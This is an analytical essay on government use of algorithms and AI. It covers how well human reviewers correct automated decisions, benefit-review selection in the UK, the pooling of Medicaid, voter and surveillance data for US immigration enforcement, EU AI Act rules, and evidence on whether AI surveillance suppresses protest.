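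Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably inflated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, close to that number, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the advice agreed, leaving nothing to change.

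The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The experimenters had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was uninformative and the cadets' response is not a good example of justified reliance. A reviewer who has learned to trust well-tested systems depends on whoever reports the tests to do so accurately.

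This doesn't show that officers in a war would do equally well. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and they were already better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which Green lists as a promising way to improve review. An office where reviewers see the score first may therefore do worse.

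The best evidence that review can work comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. Reports with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home were labeled "mandatory", and staff could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data and distorted some scores.

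De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to see whether staff had noticed the errors. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports shown with a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their decisions also followed the risk scores more closely after the tool's introduction than before, so they hadn't simply ignored it.

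This success was limited, as staff still investigated more than half of the reports with a mistaken label. "Mistaken" also means only that the tool would have given a different score with the right data, not that anybody knows what was happening in the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who arrived later would lack that earlier experience and might not do as well.

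Experiments on selective adherence are less conclusive. In one, participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits affair, did not find this pattern, perhaps because the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. A separate experiment with 124 street-level police officers found no automation bias, but suggested that officers trusted an algorithm selectively, when it confirmed their own judgement.

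These experiments used labels, scores and predictions. A language model can also supply a paragraph of reasons, which may make review harder. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. A reviewer who receives a fluent summary but not the file lacks the independent information that helped the hotline staff.

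### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Green goes further than saying that review often fails. He argues that rules requiring it do harm, and his argument has four steps:

1. Governments want to use algorithms in decisions so serious that they would not trust an algorithm to make them alone.
2. Human oversight solves this problem only if people can reliably correct the algorithm's faults.
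3. People cannot reliably do so.
4. An oversight rule therefore leaves the faults in place while removing the main objection to the system, which makes a bad system look legitimate.

Green supports the third step with field evidence as well as experiments. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently override risk scores that recommend release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The task itself is also odd, because an agency usually buys an algorithm to get better predictions than its staff can make, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

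The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the fourth step. The court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and that when it does, the judge's discretion is not enough to justify using it.

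Green also argues that oversight moves blame downwards, and this would be true even if reviewers did their jobs well. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the police leadership had chosen to give them that system. Blaming individuals may not make them more careful. In one experiment, learning about a system's errors made people check its output more thoroughly, but being reminded of their own responsibility did not.

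The Allegheny study is the obvious reply to the third step. Green acknowledges it but considers it outweighed by other evidence. "Reliably" is also a high standard. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors falls far short of it, but she is still worth having if she doesn't introduce too many of her own. The fourth step is weaker still, because it assumes that governments would repair or abandon their bad systems if there were no oversight rule. Michigan instead let MiDAS accuse people of fraud with no one checking the accusations.

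Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, publish evidence that its form of review works, and win public approval before switching the system on. He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers, and he accepts that better design may improve review, though he calls the extent of the improvement an open empirical question. Someone impressed by the Allegheny results could agree to all this, since the county's review would probably pass such a test. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has the burden of proof, and Green seems right to put it on the agency that wants the system.

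### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act is more specific than most of the rules in Green's survey. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in benefits and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

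Article 14 covers authority well and independent information to some extent, but it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An office that allowed reviewers 25 seconds per file could train them about automation bias and claim to comply, although a regulator might well reject the claim. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

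An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, Europeans can rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, but it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing".

### Staff decide, but a model selects

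A British trial poses a harder problem, because every reviewer could do an excellent job without affecting the machine's most important choice, namely which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for a "Targeted Case Review". Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. A member of staff examines each selected claim and decides whether to change the payment.

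DWP says the reviews "are not fraud investigations", though they can lead to a referral to its fraud team. But being selected is a burden even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years back, and may lose their benefit if they fail, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group whose findings appear in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*.

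The scheme has grown quickly. By March 2023, DWP had 840 review staff and had carried out 25,000 reviews, according to *DWP's targeted case review* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). Two years later, it had about 6,000 staff and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The total number of reviews had grown 46-fold and the staff sevenfold. These figures show how fast the volume of reviews can outgrow the workforce, but they don't show that staff are rushing, because the earlier ones date from the scheme's start-up period.

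In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, fewer than DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). At that rate, a million reviews would put 800,000 people with correct claims through the process.

This is a good argument for using a model. If 40% of the claims it selected for review were incorrect, staff could find the same 200,000 errors with 500,000 reviews, and needless reviews would fall from 800,000 to 300,000. Choosing claims at random or by a crude rule isn't kinder just because it doesn't use machine learning.

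But the model may also distribute the burden of review unfairly. For example, two groups might each have 100,000 claimants, with errors in 10% of claims. The model might select 20,000 people from the first group and 5,000 from the second, choosing no better than chance within each group. Flawless reviewers would then find 2,000 errors in the first group and 500 in the second. Although they decided every case correctly, 18,000 people in the first group would have had a needless review, against 4,500 in the second. The results would also make the first group look four times as error-prone, and a later model trained carelessly on those totals would select even more of its members. Reviewers could not notice this from their own files, because they never see the claims that the model did not select.

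There is some reason to worry that this could happen. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK, according to IBTimes UK. DWP understandably keeps some of the new model's criteria confidential so that fraudsters can't exploit them, but this prevents a claimant from fully contesting her selection. *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2026) records a junior minister telling Parliament that the department informs people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. If DWP treats selection as only support for a human decision, the right to a review won't help someone who wants to know why the model picked her.

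The usual statistics are little help in judging human review. An older DWP model, for example, flags suspicious requests for advances, which are payments to people still waiting for their first Universal Credit money. Over three years, staff reviewed and rejected around 7,000 flagged requests, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Those are the cases in which staff agreed with the model. Judging the review also requires knowing how many flagged requests staff approved, and how often each kind of decision was right.

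DWP could check the new model by also reviewing a random sample of claims and comparing the results by age, disability and nationality. This would show which errors the model misses and whether it selects some groups more often than their actual error rates justify. The department's top official, Sarah Healey, has said the trial will follow existing equality standards and that DWP will consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected, but without a random sample it will be hard to tell how well the model performs.

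## Government data joined and put to new uses

Function creep is the use of data or a system for a purpose other than the one a law or a responsible body authorised. HMRC suspended parents' child benefit using flight data that the Home Office holds for border control. Parents had no reason to think that booking a holiday could affect their benefit, but a cross-government board had approved the data transfer.

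Lawful data sharing, like function creep, moves data between agencies, but the law permits the second use. Mass collection gathers data about nearly everyone before anyone suspects them of anything, as a network of number-plate cameras does. Function creep doesn't require mass collection, because a government can misuse data it had good reason to collect, such as the addresses of people with public health insurance.

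The failure then goes as follows:

1. An agency collects data for a purpose that most people accept.
2. A second agency, with the power to detain or punish, obtains the data.
3. Software joins the data to other records and picks out people for officers' attention.
4. An officer acts on the result, and the person affected doesn't learn where it came from.
5. A court later finds the use unlawful, but nobody can say where all the copies are.

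### From a record to a lead

The software first has to match records that belong to the same person. Agencies often lack a common identity number, so the software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and usually gives more weight to a match on a rare surname than on a common one. Suppose 2,000 people in a country are called Maria García and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. Of the 1,999,000 possible pairs, about one in 21,900 would share a birth date, which is about 91 pairs. A program that matched records on name and birth date alone would merge each of those pairs into one person.

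A profile built from joined records can reveal things that no single agency knew. A health insurer has a woman's address, the vehicle register has her number plate, and a camera network has the times at which that plate passes a junction. With all three, an officer can work out where and when to wait for her. In *Palantir's ImmigrationOS is quietly rewiring US immigration enforcement*, Jacobs describes a platform of this kind that Palantir has built for ICE. ICE can draw on motor vehicle and Social Security records, jail and court systems, and commercial data on utilities, phones and people's movements.

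Finally, the software ranks people and sends officers the best leads, with what ICE agents call a "targeting package". According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, ICE also uses ELITE, the Palantir tool that puts possible deportation targets on a map, to find locations where many people it might detain could be based.

IBTimes UK's *ICE at Courthouse* describes an Oregon case from October 2025 in which ELITE had flagged a neighbourhood. Officers smashed the window of a van that was taking a woman to work, pulled her out and scanned her face with a phone app, which returned two different names. They detained her and about 35 other people that day. ELITE's confidence score rates how likely an address is to be current, so even a perfect score would not give officers legal grounds to arrest whoever they met there.

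### What language models add

Much of what governments know about people is in case notes, emails, tips and scanned warrants. An ordinary matching program can't easily use an address in the third paragraph of an old arrest report, but a language model can extract it and put it in a database. A clerk who needed three minutes per document would take 50,000 hours to read a million of them, or about 28 years of full-time work. The cost of that labour protected people's privacy, though nobody designed it to.

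Hendrix reports that ICE already uses commercial language models, through Palantir, to review, categorise and translate tips from the public. A spiteful neighbour's tip that might once have gone unread can now reach an officer as a summary. According to Jacobs, AI tools also draft the paperwork for subpoenas and warrants, which took investigators days and now often takes under an hour. Officials are configuring ImmigrationOS to alert them when useful data is legally restricted and to recommend the type of court order that would get it. This could make officers more likely to follow the law and ask a judge, but judges would have more requests to read in the same working day.

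### Medicaid addresses

In March 2025, President Trump ordered agency heads to "rescind or modify all agency guidance that serves as a barrier" to sharing unclassified information, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it doesn't repeal any privacy statute. But it does remove internal rules, which officials often consult before refusing a request.

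Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In July 2025 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), gave ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), daily access to the personal data of all 77 million enrollees. The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data* reports that the government didn't announce the data sharing, and that 22 states sued after the Associated Press revealed it.

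That December, the federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled that CMS could give ICE basic biographical and contact details of immigrants living in those states illegally, which he found the law clearly authorised. CMS could not share sensitive medical information, or any data about citizens and legal immigrants. The same file could contain both kinds of data, so CMS had to correctly separate what it could lawfully share from data whose sharing would be function creep.

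CMS soon failed to do so. On 7 January 2026 it sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including some in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). In April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified his order, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). In late May the judge paused the sharing. CMS then mistakenly sent ICE the same dataset again while trying to share data from other states.

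ICE deleted the second copy. A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen users still had the first one. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies but that it was technically difficult to promise ICE had found every version. When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors purged the data, it answered that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the file was no longer there.

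The government's own court filings establish all this, but they don't show that anyone was arrested because of the improper data, and the official declared that ICE had not used the second copy for law enforcement. Harm can occur without an arrest, though. A Chicago clinic told the court about a patient who put off her first prenatal visit until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid would expose her husband to deportation. Vollers reports in *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live* that she had complications that earlier visits could have addressed.

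### The Maine observers

On 20 January 2026 Xenia Pantos stopped for a few minutes on the drive to work in Portland, Maine, to watch masked immigration agents. Pantos was driving a car owned by Carly Williams, Pantos's spouse. Hours later a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security called Williams. By Williams's account in Joffe-Block's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026), he told her that people who did this were going onto a domestic terrorist watch list. When the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car in March, the border officer asked Williams about her own car, which was at home.

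In September the government acknowledged that the border stop resulted from an entry in Investigative Case Management (ICM), a Palantir system, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026). An agent known in court papers as J.C. had entered Williams's name and vehicle. The government says J.C. made records on eight people he considered potential threats to officers, so that colleagues who met them again could look them up. A 2016 privacy assessment had already described how ICM sends records to the system that border officers use to screen travellers.

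This is good evidence of what joined databases can do, but fairly weak evidence about AI, because the entry and the link would work without machine learning. The plaintiffs say agents ran facial recognition searches on photographs of observers, which would be AI's main role.

The case also shows how an accurate denial can mislead. In March, a judge refused the observers an emergency order. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that he had no evidence yet that DHS kept a database of protesters or that the observers' details were in one. In April, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that ICE had no database of protesters and that DHS had no "separate, standalone database" of people whom officers encountered but did not arrest. He also wrote that information collected in those encounters becomes an official government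 record. ICE can keep records about observers in its general case system without having a database of protesters.

Whether this was policy is still in dispute. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) argues that leaders approved of intimidation. It quotes a command centre's message about observers, "Take em home", and a department witness's testimony that agents who lead observers to the observers' own homes are acting within their duties. The plaintiffs selected this evidence, and Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) listed no ruling on the motion by late November.

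Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters* cites a Reuters report that two ICE officials confirmed that the agency has an internal system for tracking people who follow or document its work. The journalist Ken Klippenstein reported secret watchlists with code names such as "Reaper" and "Slipstream". In his letter, Lyons denies that ICE maintains or uses these watchlists, but he does not address the rest of DHS.

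### Voter rolls

In 2025 the administration expanded SAVE, a system built to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, so that states could check whole voter rolls for noncitizens. The Justice Department (DOJ) also demanded unredacted voter rolls from 49 states. According to the newsletter Banner and Backbone, at least 18 complied, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran their voters through SAVE. DHS investigators obtained 50.6 million voter records from DOJ and 48.4 million from other sources.

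An internal report from July 2026 described voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". A source told Democracy Docket, the only outlet to report the Palantir link, that the data was never entered. The report is evidence of a plan to use voter files to find people to deport, but it doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan.

When a system checks a whole electorate for something very rare, most of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are noncitizens. A check that catches 90% of the noncitizens finds 450. If it also flags 0.1% of the citizens, it adds about 5,000 names, so about 92% of the people on the list are citizens. Some of these errors come from outdated records of people who have since become citizens. According to Truthout's *SCOTUS Greenlights Use of Federal Citizenship Tool to Vet Voters*,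 the federal tool, SAVE, has flagged citizens as noncitizens in at least five states.

Staff were supposed to remove the mistakes. *High Likelihood Of Error* (2026), published on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, quotes a court order describing a quota of at least 40 reviews. Officers had no more than twelve minutes to clear each person using commercial databases, and at that pace 40 reviews take eight hours. The order also says that DHS had "enriched" the records with unknown AI tools, so a reviewer might not know whether a fact came from a voter file or was inferred by AI.

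### The defence

The Supreme Court accepted part of the government's case in September 2026, when it let the expanded SAVE system operate during an appeal. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the majority said the federal government must respond when states ask to verify voters' citizenship, and that the privacy objections "likely lack merit". Someone who agrees will regard SAVE's new role as ordinary data sharing. DHS also says it investigates threats and obstruction, not protest. Some people at demonstrations face charges of assaulting officers, and police need to keep records of suspects.

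Palantir says its customers control their own data and decide who sees it. In a statement reproduced by Attack of the Fanboy, the company said its employees use a customer's dataset only to help integrate and analyse it, and confirmed that it had purged the Medicaid file on the government's instructions. Palantir has also long argued that its software protects rights because it can limit who opens each record and log what they do with it, protections that a spreadsheet emailed between officials lacks.

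Logs can expose abuse by officials. London's Metropolitan Police credits Palantir's technology with helping to uncover misconduct by the head of its volunteer force, according to a later issue of Banner and Backbone (2026). In the Maine case, someone traced a border stop to one agent's entry, presumably because the systems record who enters what.

But access controls would not have stopped J.C., who had permission, or the transfer of the Medicaid file, which went through a chat program. A log deters misuse only if somebody independent reads it and can impose consequences. It also can't show whether an entry is true, and would store a false report along with the time and the name of the officer who filed it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Oregon found that an ICE officer had lied in an arrest report, writing that he had known a man's immigration status before stopping him. The judge said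 this called into question every such report that ICE officers had completed in the state, according to KLCC's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026).

Deletion may become even harder. ICE is moving its old case records into a new Palantir platform that will combine them with outside data and link people, cars and addresses. An earlier ICE analytics system tagged each analytical product with its source, so deleting the source generally deleted the product too. Biometric Update found no public explanation of whether the new platform will do the same. If it doesn't, a chart connecting Williams to other observers could remain even after a court ordered ICE to remove her record.

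### Courts and town councils

Judges have stopped much of this. On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down DOJ's voter-roll programme, finding that the department had exceeded its authority and that the policy had removed citizens from the rolls. DOJ appealed, arguing that no such policy existed, and asked her to suspend the ruling during the appeal. She refused on 2 November, as Berg (2026) reports in *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*. DOJ had also sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their rolls, and by mid-October all 26 judges who had issued final rulings had thrown out the cases.

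Another judge barred DHS from election-related field operations in nine states against people whom agents should know or suspect were citizens. The order applied until the polls closed on 3 November. On 30 October, an appeals court refused to make California set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people whom DHS had listed as likely noncitizens, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026).

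These rulings give only partial protection. Sooknanan's order bars DOJ from passing on the states' files, but DHS already holds nearly 100 million records, and voting and privacy groups have had to sue separately to get them deleted. Chhabria's limits on Medicaid data protect only people in the states that sued, and CMS broke those limits twice. A suit can also fail because the people bringing it lack standing, the legal right to bring the case. On 2 November a judge declined for this reason to block the administration's demands for changes to voter rolls, which Democratic officials had challenged, even though the judge thought the demands "may indeed be unlawful" (Konnath, 2026, *No Imminent Harm In DOJ Voter List Threats, DC Judge Says*).

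Towns can cancel surveillance contracts without proving that anyone broke the law. Flock Safety runs about 120,000 AI-powered number-plate cameras across 49 states and serves more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, counts 214 cities that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The company plans to cut about 18% of its staff, according to a Reuters report relayed by Banner and Backbone. Cancelling a contract stops new collection in that town, which is more than most lawsuits achieve. But cameras in the next town can still record the same drivers, and other agencies may keep the trip records they have already copied.

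### What Europe prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The ban most relevant to function creep is the one on social scoring. Authorities and companies may not use AI to score people over time on their behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A welfare office that cut benefits because of a score based on people's social media posts would probably break this rule.

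The article also bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, though police may use AI to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. It bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage, which is how Clearview AI, an ICE contractor, obtained its images. It also bans sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer such things as their religion or political opinions.

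The EU AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police also need a law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards. Using facial recognition on recorded footage isn't banned but falls under the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of those rules. The Act's national security exemption applies to these bans too.

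Article 5 would probably not prohibit a European ELITE, because a tool that finds the current addresses of people the state wants to deport needn't score their behaviour or predict a crime. An older rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, purpose limitation, offers better protection. It forbids using personal data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting it, and a parallel directive covers the police. But legislators can authorise new purposes, within limits that courts enforce, so a determined parliamentary majority can legalise much function creep.

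### Whether joined data makes abuse likely

The argument that joining government data leads to abuse has three premises: officials gain the capacity to abuse people's data, some of them have a motive, and weak detection lets them avoid being caught.

The evidence is strongest for capacity because it comes mainly from government filings and contracts rather than from guesses about what officials want. An entry one agent made in January affected a traveller at the border in March. Still, more data doesn't automatically mean more power. A former ICE deputy field office director said officers are "drowning in leads and data", and ICE plans to hire about 142 contract analysts to make sense of it.

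The evidence of motive is stronger for some kinds of abuse than for others. The administration openly says it wants to use health records to deport people. It is less certain that leaders want to punish critics. Williams's phone call suggests that at least one agent wanted to frighten observers, but the government told the court in March that the agents in Maine had acted on their own. Other governments, including China's and Iran's, have watched their critics much more openly.

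Detection is the hardest premise to assess because unnoticed abuses are missing from the evidence. Williams learned about her record because an agent phoned her and a border officer asked about the wrong car. A more discreet agent could have made the same entry without her knowing. The government took eight months from the call to acknowledge what had happened, even with a lawsuit under way. Detection has worked better where the victims included state governments with lawyers, as in the Medicaid case.

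The risk of abuse also depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose 10,000 officials can search a system and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of abusers is 10 a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Some abuse is therefore almost certain in any large system, even if nearly everybody who uses it is honest. Organised abuse requires superiors who order or ignore it and officers who take part, and the size of the database has little effect on whether they do.

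## How well AI repression works

In this scenario, a government uses AI to keep its opponents from gathering. Police identify people who might organise a protest and stop them early, and everyone else decides that taking part is too dangerous. Strikes and demonstrations then no longer check the government, even if most people privately want it gone. A government can still fail to silence its opponents after joining its databases and finding officers willing to misuse them.

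AI could help police with three tasks. They can use it to identify someone they already have on file, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a passport photo. They can use it to deter protesters, who stay at home because they expect a camera to recognise them. They can also try to predict which of millions of apparently ordinary people will cause trouble later. A system may do one of these tasks well and another badly. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that findings on surveillance and protest are inconsistent partly because researchers lump such different technologies together.

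### Finding people the police already know

AI has worked best at identifying people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt many claims about the technology, but they accept that it can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

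Moscow's Sfera system lets passengers pay metro fares with their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters in Moscow also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun.

There is larger-scale evidence from China. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. It began with population databases and identity scanners in places such as hotels and railway stations, and later added street cameras. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in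 counties that had it with changes in those that didn't.

After the first phase, counties with a finished system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than the comparison would predict. In counties that piloted the cameras, the authorities arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than elsewhere. The average was 0.13 per county, so political arrests nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system. Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep everyone content with public services. Once he can tell them apart, it is cheaper to jail the committed ones.

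The arrests suggest that police found more of the people they wanted, but they don't suggest that protest declined. Much of the technology was ordinary database software. By 2017, when the data end, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Police may have already jailed most dissidents, or the remaining ones may have learned to hide, but Xu's data don't show which.

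### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. The researchers counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts for the names of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. Because the contracts named the buyer, they could match unrest to purchases by quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city.

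Police purchases of AI rose in the quarter after unrest. This makes the technology's effectiveness hard to measure. Police buy the most AI where unrest is most common, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether anyone turns out in a particular city. They worked out statistically which weather tends to go with unrest, then tested whether that weather had less effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI.

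An increase in AI of one standard deviation, roughly a prefecture's typical distance from the average, reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras halved that effect, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought also made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

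The evidence is only suggestive. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the effect of AI is statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. In average weather, larger combined stocks of AI and cameras were associated with more unrest, perhaps because police bought the equipment where unrest was growing. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, though the pattern was similar for demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

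"AI-tocracy", a study of China, also found that police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, and such contracts tripled the likelihood that a company would begin exporting. Repression at home can therefore help pay for products that other governments buy.

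### Deterring people who think they are watched

Facial recognition seems to have helped reduce unrest in China mostly by letting police find people, rather than by making people afraid of being watched. Jeremy Bentham relied on that fear in the panopticon, his eighteenth-century design for a round prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because they could never be sure that nobody was looking. If surveillance deterred protesters mainly in this way, ordinary cameras should have reduced unrest even without facial recognition, but they did not.

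Surveillance appears to deter people more in survey studies. An experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities, reported in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020), supported the view that both kinds of surveillance discourage civic participation. However, students' survey answers are weaker evidence than whether protests took place. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying.

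Iran is the clearest example of deterrence failing. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras probably failed to deter women mainly because too many were willing to risk punishment, since a camera can detect an uncovered head fairly easily.

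People also do much of the surveillance that is credited to AI. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that authoritarian control in China depends less on facial recognition and GPS tracking than on the people the Communist Party mobilises. Technology can make those people more diligent. The Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University describes a study of 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts covering digital surveillance of government workers as well as citizens. "Grid workers", who monitor households and mediate disputes, must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. The researchers argue that watching these workers can reduce protest even without more surveillance of the public.

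### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to fail at prediction. A system that scores people for political risk needs a threshold above which police act. If officials set it too low, police harass many innocent people, who become angry, and if they set it too high, real opponents go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and expect governments to alternate between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash.

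The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are so rare that most flags are wrong, as with flags for noncitizens on the voter rolls. In a city of a million people with 100 serious opponents, a system that correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else would flag 99 opponents and 9,999 other people. Only about 1% of its flags would be right.

This arithmetic depends on the error rate as well as on how rare opponents are, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that "no amount of processing power" can change it. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent people, about 100 of them would be on the list and half the flags would be right.

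Police could get the same improvement by combining several checks, none of them better than the first. Suppose they put everyone on the list through a second check that is also 99% accurate, and those who fail it through a third. If the checks make their errors independently, the list shrinks quickly:

| Checks failed | Opponents on the list | Innocent people on the list | Share of flags that are right |
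|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

That result depends on the checks making independent errors. A second check that makes the same errors as the first adds nothing. If the first two checks both use movement data, a travelling salesman may fail both. Suppose an innocent person who fails the first check has a 50% chance of failing the second. About 5,000 innocent people then remain flagged alongside 98 opponents, so only about 2% of the flags are right.

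Private messages or an informer's report would depend less on movement data than another program analysing the same journeys would. Reading the messages of all 10,098 people, at two hours each, would take about 11 officers one year. A large police force could afford that, and a language model could make it much cheaper.

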